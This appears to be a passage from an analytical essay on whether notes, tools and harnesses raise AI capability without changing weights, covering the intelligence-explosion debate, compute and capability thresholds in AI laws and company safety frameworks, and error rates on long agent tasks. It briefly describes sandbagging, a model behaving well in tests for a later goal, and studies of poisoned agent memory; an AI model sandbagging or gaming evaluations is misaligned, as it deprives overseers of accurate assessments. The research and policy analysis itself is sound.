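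Aids can also change which model performs better. GLM 5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 32.7% of attempts without skill files and 58.4% with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 51.5% without the files in the same harness, so GLM 5.1 with the files beat GPT-5.5 without them. When both had the files, GPT-5.5 was ahead, with 67.3%.

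## What the human case can show about AI

Writers on AI have mostly used human history to address broad questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people will keep up, rather than whether notes help a particular model. They tend to agree that external tools account for much of what people can do today, but disagree about what follows from that.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on better brains

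Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until AI far exceeds human ability. François Chollet, the engineer who later devised the first ARC puzzles, argued against this in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*.

Chollet starts from how much a brain depends on its surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. Since then people have built up books, mathematics, computers and science, and Chollet thinks most human intelligence now lies in these ("We are our tools"). Civilization has therefore been improving its own ability to solve problems for thousands of years, and a better brain would improve only one part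 of a large system. He compares this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't make the factory produce more. He also thinks this self-improvement has brought only steady progress, since physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. He expects AI to continue at roughly that pace.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading proponent of the explosion idea, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that no mind works apart from its environment, but asks why that should slow down an AI. A person has to read a tool's output and type in instructions. An AI could run on the same computer as its programs and stored knowledge and exchange data with them constantly. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that didn't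 stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also objects to treating a faster version of an old process as nothing new, a mistake he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". Governments have managed to control hydrogen bombs, but it would be foolish to conclude that they could control a supernova.

Yudkowsky's best example is the board game Go. People built up knowledge of Go over many generations and passed it on through game records and the teaching of masters. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and became far stronger than any human after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the wider problems that people solve with the help of their civilization.

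Go has exact rules, though, so a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer, while a chemist has to wait for the reaction. Yudkowsky allows for such delays in a thought experiment about AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who can't do new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI research might then go only 50 times faster. That would still be an enormous change, but the actual speedup would depend on how much of AI research can proceed, like Go, without waiting for slow experiments.

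Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science hasn't sped up recently, and he blames bureaucracy. For longer periods, he points to the exponential growth of the world economy. That growth also reflects more people and machinery, so it's a poor measure of how well anyone solves problems, but Chollet doesn't have a good measure either.

In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) takes a position between them. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives a person great influence, but he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because people use tools to build better tools. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and physicists now run simulations on them. If Barak is right, Chollet's emphasis on tools works against his conclusion, because an AI that can make its own tools quickly would be improving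 the part of the system that Chollet thinks matters most.

### Whether people share the gain

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split the "slippery" idea of intelligence into capability and power. A system can be very capable and still have little power if people decide what it may do.

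In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, and not because of biology. They therefore object to comparing an AI with an unaided human, since people can use AI too and an advance in AI often improves the performance of both. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people with simple software at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They accept that chess is different, because a computer's speed is decisive there.

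The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He says evolution never rewarded anyone on the African savanna for making the most accurate possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought biology set the limit. Somebody from the savanna couldn't forecast an election at all, they say, but modern forecasters can because they have polls, data and training. They think the little error that remains is mostly due to chance, which no amount of computation can remove.

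This answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that the person will keep contributing. For a time, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the person adds almost nothing. Professional Go players seem to have improved by studying with programs, yet the programs still beat them easily. So people can benefit from better programs and still fall further behind them. If an AI beats people who have good software of their own, there is little reassurance in the fact that tools made people powerful in the past.

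The two sides also disagree about how soon the question will be settled. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will overcome the limits on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of those limits lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. *AI is not normal technology*, another response to their essay, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

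The philosopher Neil Levy reached a similarly hopeful conclusion earlier, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). He argues that humans succeed because they accumulate culture, and that raw intelligence achieves much less without it. The crews of two well-equipped British ships died after ice trapped them near King William Island in the Arctic in 1846, but Roald Amundsen later survived two winters there because the local Netsilik Inuit taught him how. Levy concedes that an AI could learn human culture from digitized books and journals and then improve on it. But he expects people to benefit, since useful inventions tend to spread, even between enemies. He also thinks an AI would have a reason to keep people around, because groups reason better when their members disagree.

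Levy admits that an AI might simulate disagreement instead, or develop a culture that leaves people behind. The history of writing partly supports the second worry. In principle anyone could learn to read, but for about five thousand years most people never did. An invention can spread only to people who can use it, and people may not be able to follow methods that an AI devised for itself.

### Pope and Kulveit on the human takeoff

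Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities spread quickly to many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often cite humans as an example, because evolution shaped brains slowly for millions of years and then human capability rose sharply in a comparatively short time.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human case by a peculiar kind of waste. An animal learns all its life, and when it dies that learning dies with it. Only its genes carry anything forward. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation had learned, and Pope estimates the effect as follows:

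1. A brain makes at least two small adjustments per second as it learns.
2. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments.
3. If only one part in 10,000 survives in culture, about 120,000 adjustments get through in the time natural selection takes to make one.

By this estimate, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to compare one adjustment in a brain with one generation of selection, though Pope thinks the adjustment is probably worth more.

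Pope then argues that AI training has no comparable waste to remove. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run, and the results stay in the weights. They don't train a vast number of models and discard what each learned before making one slight change and starting again. Each leading model also uses so much more computation than the last that even perfect reuse of the earlier computation wouldn't cause a jump like the human one. Pope concludes that the human takeoff is no evidence about AI. He thinks progress could become fast if AI systems do AI research or gather new data for their own training, but he expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and developers can study both in current systems.

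Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thinks this account of evolution is speculative at best. Animals had ways of passing things on long before humans did. Young animals copy their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. He takes them as a sign that brains already had plenty of capacity for copying. (They are weak evidence, since the macaques in which researchers discovered them are poor imitators.) If ways of passing on knowledge already existed, he says, their discovery can't explain the takeoff.

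He suggests instead that culture began a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread, varied and competed across many brains at once. Something small might have set it off, such as the first thing worth copying in a species that was already good at copying. In that case the change could have been very sudden, and a similar change in AI can't be dismissed in advance.

One objection to Kulveit is that without language, copying and dam-building pass on hardly any general knowledge, so the waste Pope describes was real. Kulveit answers that language is the kind of invention that could cause a sudden jump. Experiments with children don't settle the question either. In one that Levy describes, adults showed children an inefficient way to pull in sweets with a rake. The children tended to copy it, while chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better. Humans today are evidently unusual copiers,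 but Kulveit points out that people have lived with culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, so the copying could be a result of culture rather than its cause.

Kulveit shows that the human takeoff is too poorly understood for Pope to rule it out as a guide to AI, but he doesn't show that AI will make a sudden jump. Pope's description of how developers train models doesn't depend on the evolutionary story, and people can check it directly.

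However, that description leaves out that notes can carry what a model learns from one session to the next. As Kulveit observes, GPT-4 loses whatever a user has taught it when the chat ends. In this respect a session is like the life of one of Pope's animals, and a file of notes is like culture. The loss is less serious for a model, because every session begins with everything that training put into the weights. Models also can't yet reliably decide what to write down, since those in SkillsBench did worse with skill files they had written themselves than with none. But Pope's argument can't rule out a large gain from notes, because his comparison is about training and the notes come afterwards.

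### Where brains and models differ

The argument from precedent assumes that a model stands to its harness as a brain stands to its aids. There is a real similarity. Both have a small working space and can do much longer tasks when they have somewhere to write, and neither benefits from an aid it can't use. The differences are at least as important:

| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
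| Before the first aid | Knows nothing of the written record | Has much of it in the weights from training |
| Effect of using an aid | Changes the brain through practice | Leaves the weights as they were |
| Sharing a useful note | Others must learn to read, then read it | Software copies it to every instance, or running copy, of the model |
| Making the knowledge permanent | Each person has to learn it again | A developer can train later models on it |
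| Developing a new aid | Often centuries | Often days |

A model without tools has already been trained on the written record, so it is more like an educated adult without a library than someone born before writing. Human history includes the whole gain from no writing to modern libraries, so it probably exaggerates how much notes can add to a model. The SkillsBench results fit this, since skill files helped least in programming and mathematics, which training covers well. But training on the written record also weakens Chollet's case for slow progress. He says that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", whereas a model starts with a good deal of civilization already in its weights.

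The written record has gaps, though. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia saw Aboriginal people grind the seeds of the nardoo plant to make cakes. The explorers did the same but skipped the roasting that came first, which according to Levy probably hastened their deaths. A model's training data may likewise contain little about skills that people demonstrate but seldom write down. It also can't include a company's private files or yesterday's work on a project. An aid can still add a great deal in such cases.

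Because a model's weights are fixed during use, the gain from an aid is easier to measure in a model than in a person. But human history has no example of the case it is used to predict, in which an aid improves performance without changing the system that uses it. People made their gains with brains that years of reading and arithmetic had altered. A model can follow a worked example in its context window, but it loses the method when the example is removed.

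Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model the practice in advance, as OpenAI does when it trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible to them. A model will probably benefit less from an unfamiliar kind of aid, at least until someone trains a new version to use it.

An AI's notes are easy to copy, which supports the view that aids can raise capability widely and suggests that this need not take long. Yudkowsky remarks that every newborn human starts from scratch, whereas software can copy knowledge directly. A company could write a better instruction file in the morning and have every instance of a model using it by the afternoon. All the instances have the same weights, so a file that helps one will usually help the others with similar work.

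A mistake in the file would spread just as quickly. Human readers catch errors in a text partly because they know different things and want different conclusions. Levy emphasizes this, and if he is right, a thousand copies of one model would be worse at checking a note than a thousand people, because they would tend to miss the same errors. The human record of gradual correction is therefore a weaker guide to what identical models would do with shared notes. Yudkowsky thinks human groups combine their abilities badly. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. But they chose each move by vote, a crude way to combine what they knew.

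Training notes back into a model's weights has no human counterpart. A mathematician's child still has to learn the times tables, but a developer can collect the methods that worked for one model and train the next on them. This strengthens the case that gains will accumulate, perhaps faster than they did for people. However, the human precedent concerns gains without any change in the brain, so it doesn't cover a model with new weights. A test without tools should detect at least some of that model's improvement. Somebody also has to check the notes, since training on bad ones would make their mistakes harder to remove. A computer can check whether a program runs correctly more easily than it can check a historical judgment or a business plan.

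The difference in development time is the strongest reason to doubt predictions of slow progress. More than two thousand years passed between Babylonian place value and decimal numerals with a zero, while Claude Opus 5 wrote 269 programs for itself in one test run. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the model started with programming languages and methods that people had already invented. A model might need much longer to find a new notation as important as place value. Even so, the pace at which humans developed their aids is very weak evidence of how soon a model will have better ones.

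This is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change than for Chollet's, because theirs depends on how fast people and institutions adopt a technology. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment although everyone can see the harm in the delay. A programmer might write a new harness within a week that greatly improves what a model can do, but a hospital that wanted to use the result would still have to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible when it goes wrong.

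## How AI thresholds are defined and tested

The argument from precedent is an objection to thresholds based on the unaided model, but not all AI rules use such thresholds. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States start from the amount of computation used to train a model, which tools don't affect. Companies start from what a model can do, and most plan to test it with tools.

### Counting operations

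Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

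Developers can estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND.

C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from the work that each weight requires for each token:

1. To predict a token, the model multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations.
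2. To learn from the error, the training software works backwards through the model to find out how the weight should change. This takes about 4 more.

For a model with 4 × 10¹¹ weights and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵.

That is over the European threshold and about a third of the American one. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and, by Meta's estimate, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N should include only those.

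Suppose a company gives this model a folder of notes, some skill files and a search engine. N and D stay the same, so C is still 3.6 × 10²⁵. Reading the files takes extra computation, roughly 10¹⁵ operations for a skill file of 1,200 tokens at 2 per weight per token, but this happens while the model is in use and doesn't count as training.

The notes would affect C only if someone trained the model on them. Training on a billion tokens of notes would add 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.01% of C. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. Here that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

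European law can take tools into account. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold of 10²⁵, and the criteria in an annex to the AI Act include "the tools it has access to". But the Commission has to choose to do this, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

Compute thresholds are useful because a developer can calculate a model's training compute, C, before the model exists. Lawmakers therefore use them to choose which developers have duties, and leave those developers to define the dangerous capabilities. California, for example, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify those capabilities. GovAI, a policy research institute, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

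### Tools as extra training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure the gains from tools and from training in the same unit. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much more training computation a model would have needed to improve as much without the tool. If a model with a search engine does as well on a test as one with five times the training computation and no search engine, the gain is 5.

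The review covered tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on specially generated data. Most of the improvements it examined raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some raised it more than a twentyfold increase would. With a fivefold gain, the model in the example would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, above the American threshold, although its legal total would still be 3.6 × 10²⁵.

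These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results for models that are long out of date. Each gain also applies to a particular task. Notes helped GPT-4o far more on the Game of 24 than on engineering questions, so no single number could describe how much they help. Two gains of 5 would not necessarily combine to make 25.

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the changes OpenAI had made to GPT-4 after its initial training improved the model's performance as an agent about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Those changes included further training, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of tools alone.

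The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, used a similar unit, called "effective compute", to compare new models with old ones. For improvements to prompts and scaffolds, the company counted months instead, because it had no better way to measure their effect.

### What a capability threshold describes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and even during development for a model that reaches Critical.

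A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. This threshold therefore fits Norman's system view, because it compares two people with aids, one who has the model and one who has only a search engine and other older software. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar comparison for new kinds of weapon, with the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

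Elsewhere, OpenAI includes the model's own tools in the threshold. A "tool-augmented model" can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied this level to a model for the first time in September 2026, on the grounds that Astra could do such things "with the right tools and access".

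OpenAI may soon change these definitions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. In November it still used the old levels to rate another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, although the company dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

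Anthropic's current thresholds mostly refer to "AI systems", and one depends on how people use the system. It covers AI that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later, but only if people rely on the system heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets. One company could therefore reach this threshold while another running the same weights does not. Anthropic will consider a separate threshold, for automated research, met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The second condition can't be tested on a model in isolation, because it depends on the work of the whole company.

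Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for "models or systems", each defined as the minimum capability a model needs to cause severe harm in a particular way. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels for less severe risks, including one for stealth and situational awareness.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, applies to models. Each company that signs it sets its own risk tiers and must define them in terms of what the model can do. The Code contains no fixed capability levels.

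### What the testers must give the model

A threshold that mentions only "the model" may still involve tools, because the testing rules on elicitation can require them. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance.

OpenAI's testing rules are the most specific of the three companies'. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, testers have to use its strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try training the model further, since an attacker could do the same. They also have to allow for sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a test than it would in real use.

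Google DeepMind says it seeks to test a model with suitable scaffolding and extra computation, to assess the systems that people are likely to build with it. For automated AI research, it can also look at how much AI is speeding up its own researchers. The company reasons that outsiders may work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that nobody is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. Measuring the speedup in effect tests the model together with the tools its researchers actually use.

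Anthropic, by contrast, has made its testing rules less specific. In 2025 its testers had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get dangerous results, and to consider scaffolding, further training and expert prompts. Anthropic now promises "significant effort" in investigating the risks, for example through capability tests, and must publish the results. It has no rule about which tools to include in the tests, though it may well still use good ones.

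Having a rule doesn't guarantee a good test. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic methods, such as asking the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result.

The European code is stricter and requires testers to match both the skill of likely attackers and the expected conditions of use, including the same scaffolding and tools. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies includes "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques". A later edition from METR (2025) quotes the code's definition of "state-of-the-art", which means going beyond best practice, so a harness that was good enough last year may not be good enough now.

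### When the weights stay the same

Even a careful test covers only the aids that exist when it is run. Someone may build a much better harness six months later, when the model is already on sale. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Under OpenAI's rules, a new model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change to an existing product can trigger a new round of tests. Such changes include "significant new features", so a better memory system might qualify. A memory system built by another company would not automatically trigger tests, but OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation methods and will reassess its tests as needed.

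Google DeepMind tests a new model before releasing it to the public. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the difference could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. It checks for such differences after a round of further training. A new harness involves no training, so it wouldn't trigger this check, but the company also monitors models after release and may test more often if progress speeds up.

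Under its 2025 rule, Anthropic had to consider a full set of tests once a model was four times ahead in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in training methods, prompts and scaffolds had accumulated. The second condition could apply to a model whose weights hadn't changed. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months, with a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable one. Old models therefore stay under review, but the company doesn't have to test them again with the latest tools.

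Under the European code, companies must update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, and the code lists access to new tools as an example. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In California, a developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. It isn't clear whether a better harness would count as a substantial modification.

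### Leaving room for error

A safety margin allows for what testers missed and what people may add later. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed the tests and the level of concern. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single very good enhancement could have used up the whole buffer.

Anthropic dropped the number for its buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer. The next version of the policy still required some margin. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in tools and methods, or else treat the model as having crossed it. The 2026 policy has no general margin of this kind.

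Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, but it sets no standard distance between the two. OpenAI includes uncertainty in its judgment but gives no figure. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It decided more than three weeks later that Astra was at that level. The European code requires a margin that covers weak elicitation and later improvements, but lets the company decide how large it should be.

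| Rule | What the threshold describes | Tools in the test | What prompts a new assessment | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, California and New York compute thresholds | Computation used in training | None, since there is no test | More training | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI systems, in one case their use and access | Not specified | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Not specified |
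| OpenAI, 2025 | The model, in places with tools | The best scaffolds available | A new model or agent, or significant new features | Yes, without a figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Models or systems | Suitable scaffolding | A materially more capable version | Yes, without a figure |
| EU Code of Practice | The model, in tiers the company sets | Those expected in use | A material change, including new tools, or six months for top models | Yes, without a figure |

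The criticism in the argument from precedent therefore applies fully to the compute thresholds, except for the Commission's power to designate smaller models. It mostly doesn't apply to the tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind or under the European code, though these still don't cover tools that appear after the test. For Anthropic, whether it applies depends on what the testers choose to do.

The same criticism would apply to a measure OpenAI has since suggested. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, and that it considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next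 token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Adding a search engine or a folder of notes to the harness wouldn't change the score on a standard text, just as it doesn't change C. But OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other tests, which could include tools.

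## Whether notes and tools can carry a model past a threshold

A model supposedly crosses a threshold once it has both long-horizon agency and situational awareness, because it can then behave well in tests for the sake of a later goal. If notes and tools can supply either ability, a model might cross that threshold months after its developer tested it, without any change to its weights.

### Small errors on long tasks

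Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten steps and 50% for 69. Now suppose keeping notes and checking its work lets the model correct nine errors in ten before moving on. One step in a thousand is then left wrong, and the model has a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps.

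Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the longest task that the model finishes with probability s has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. Cutting a small error rate to a tenth makes H about ten times larger, whatever chance of success is required:

| Chance of finishing | Steps, at 99% per step | Steps, at 99.9% per step |
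|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 |
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 1% | 458 | 4,603 |

The top row matters most to a business that wants reliable work, and the bottom row to an attacker who needs only one success in a hundred tries.

### Ord's half-life and its critics

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord measured their length by the time a person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he reanalyzed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

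Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. If he is right, notes and checks would help mainly by letting agents recover.

The constant rate doesn't fit all the data. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues found them a sixth to a quarter as long in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord also noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. About half of them succeeded at 1.5-hour tasks, which implies that 6% would succeed at 12-hour tasks, but over 20% did.

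Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a curve in which the failure rate can change during a task. If t is the length of a task divided by the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success is

P = (½)^(tᵏ).

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The differences are large even for agents that do equally well on one-hour tasks:

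| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors than agents are. Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and gave up the constant hazard rate. He also warned that Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, yet the two differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length agents can complete 99% of the time.

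Ord may have given up too soon. In a footnote to his first paper, he pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 10%. Then 37% of attempts fail in the first ten minutes, 25% of the rest fail in the next ten, and 17% of those still going fail in the ten after that. The rate seems to fall only because most of the attempts at hard tasks have already failed.

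Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at a task about as often as it succeeds once at a task twice as long. Zhao found no clear sign in METR's data that the rate falls during a task for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data sets, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer set, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. The method assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short one continued, and nobody can check that with these data.

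In separate experiments, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that assuming a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The figures of 69 and 693 steps are therefore a fair guide to how much error correction helps, but a poor predictor of how a particular agent will do.

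### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports far more than a tenfold gain from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Five disks take 31 moves, six take 63 and twenty take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

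Meyerson and colleagues split the work into single moves:

1. The software gives the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
3. The software throws away replies that are too long or badly formatted, since these are more often wrong. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
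4. The winning position goes to a fresh copy of the model, which sees nothing of the earlier work.

If the model is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the answer that gets k votes ahead is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The system made every move correctly.

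The puzzle suits this method better than most projects would, because a short line of text describes the position completely and the researchers supplied the strategy. The software also kept track of the goal, so the model never had to. Still, the whole system pursued one goal through a million dependent steps, using a model that could not do so by itself.

### When errors get into the notes

The tenfold gain in the simple example depends on the check catching nine in ten of all the model's errors. If half of the errors look correct once they are in the notes, the check misses those and catches nine in ten of the rest. The error rate is then 0.55% per step, and the model has an even chance of finishing 126 steps instead of 693. If the check catches nothing, the model has an even chance of finishing only 69 steps, the same as without the check.

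Notes can also make a model perform worse. If a model books each meeting in a separate session and misreads a client's time zone once, it will get one meeting wrong. If it saves the wrong time zone in its notes, it may get every later meeting with that client wrong.

Errors aren't independent even within a session. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less affected. Removing the earlier record helped. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering weren't affected by the wrong totals, so newer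 models may have less trouble with this.

Saved notes cause similar problems over longer periods. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's memory, which raised its rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When they asked the model to find the fault, it reported none in two thirds of cases. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), the failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with a distorted memory than with a correct one. Some distortions arose without tampering, as when a model condensed its notes and recorded plans as already under way.

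Mistaken plans may do the most damage to a model's ability to act over long tasks. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) compared six kinds of false memory in two small models and found that errors about plans significantly changed how the conversation later went. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes a related problem, which it calls "context poisoning". While playing a Pokémon game, the model wrote false information about the game into its goals and summaries, and sometimes pursued an impossible goal for a very long time.

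Deleting a bad note may not be enough. *StateWise* (2026) reports that removing a wrong record made agents less harmful but left them without information they needed for the task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent may also infer a bad rule again after someone deletes it, because the record of what the agent did when it followed the rule contains the same mistake.

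To avoid this, Wang and colleagues had agents keep the records of past tasks but discard the lessons they drew from them after each use. They compared this with keeping the lessons, and also tested a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation and purchases in a simulated online shop. These are the success rates on new tasks, with the weights fixed throughout:

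| Model and task | No memory | Lessons kept | Lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

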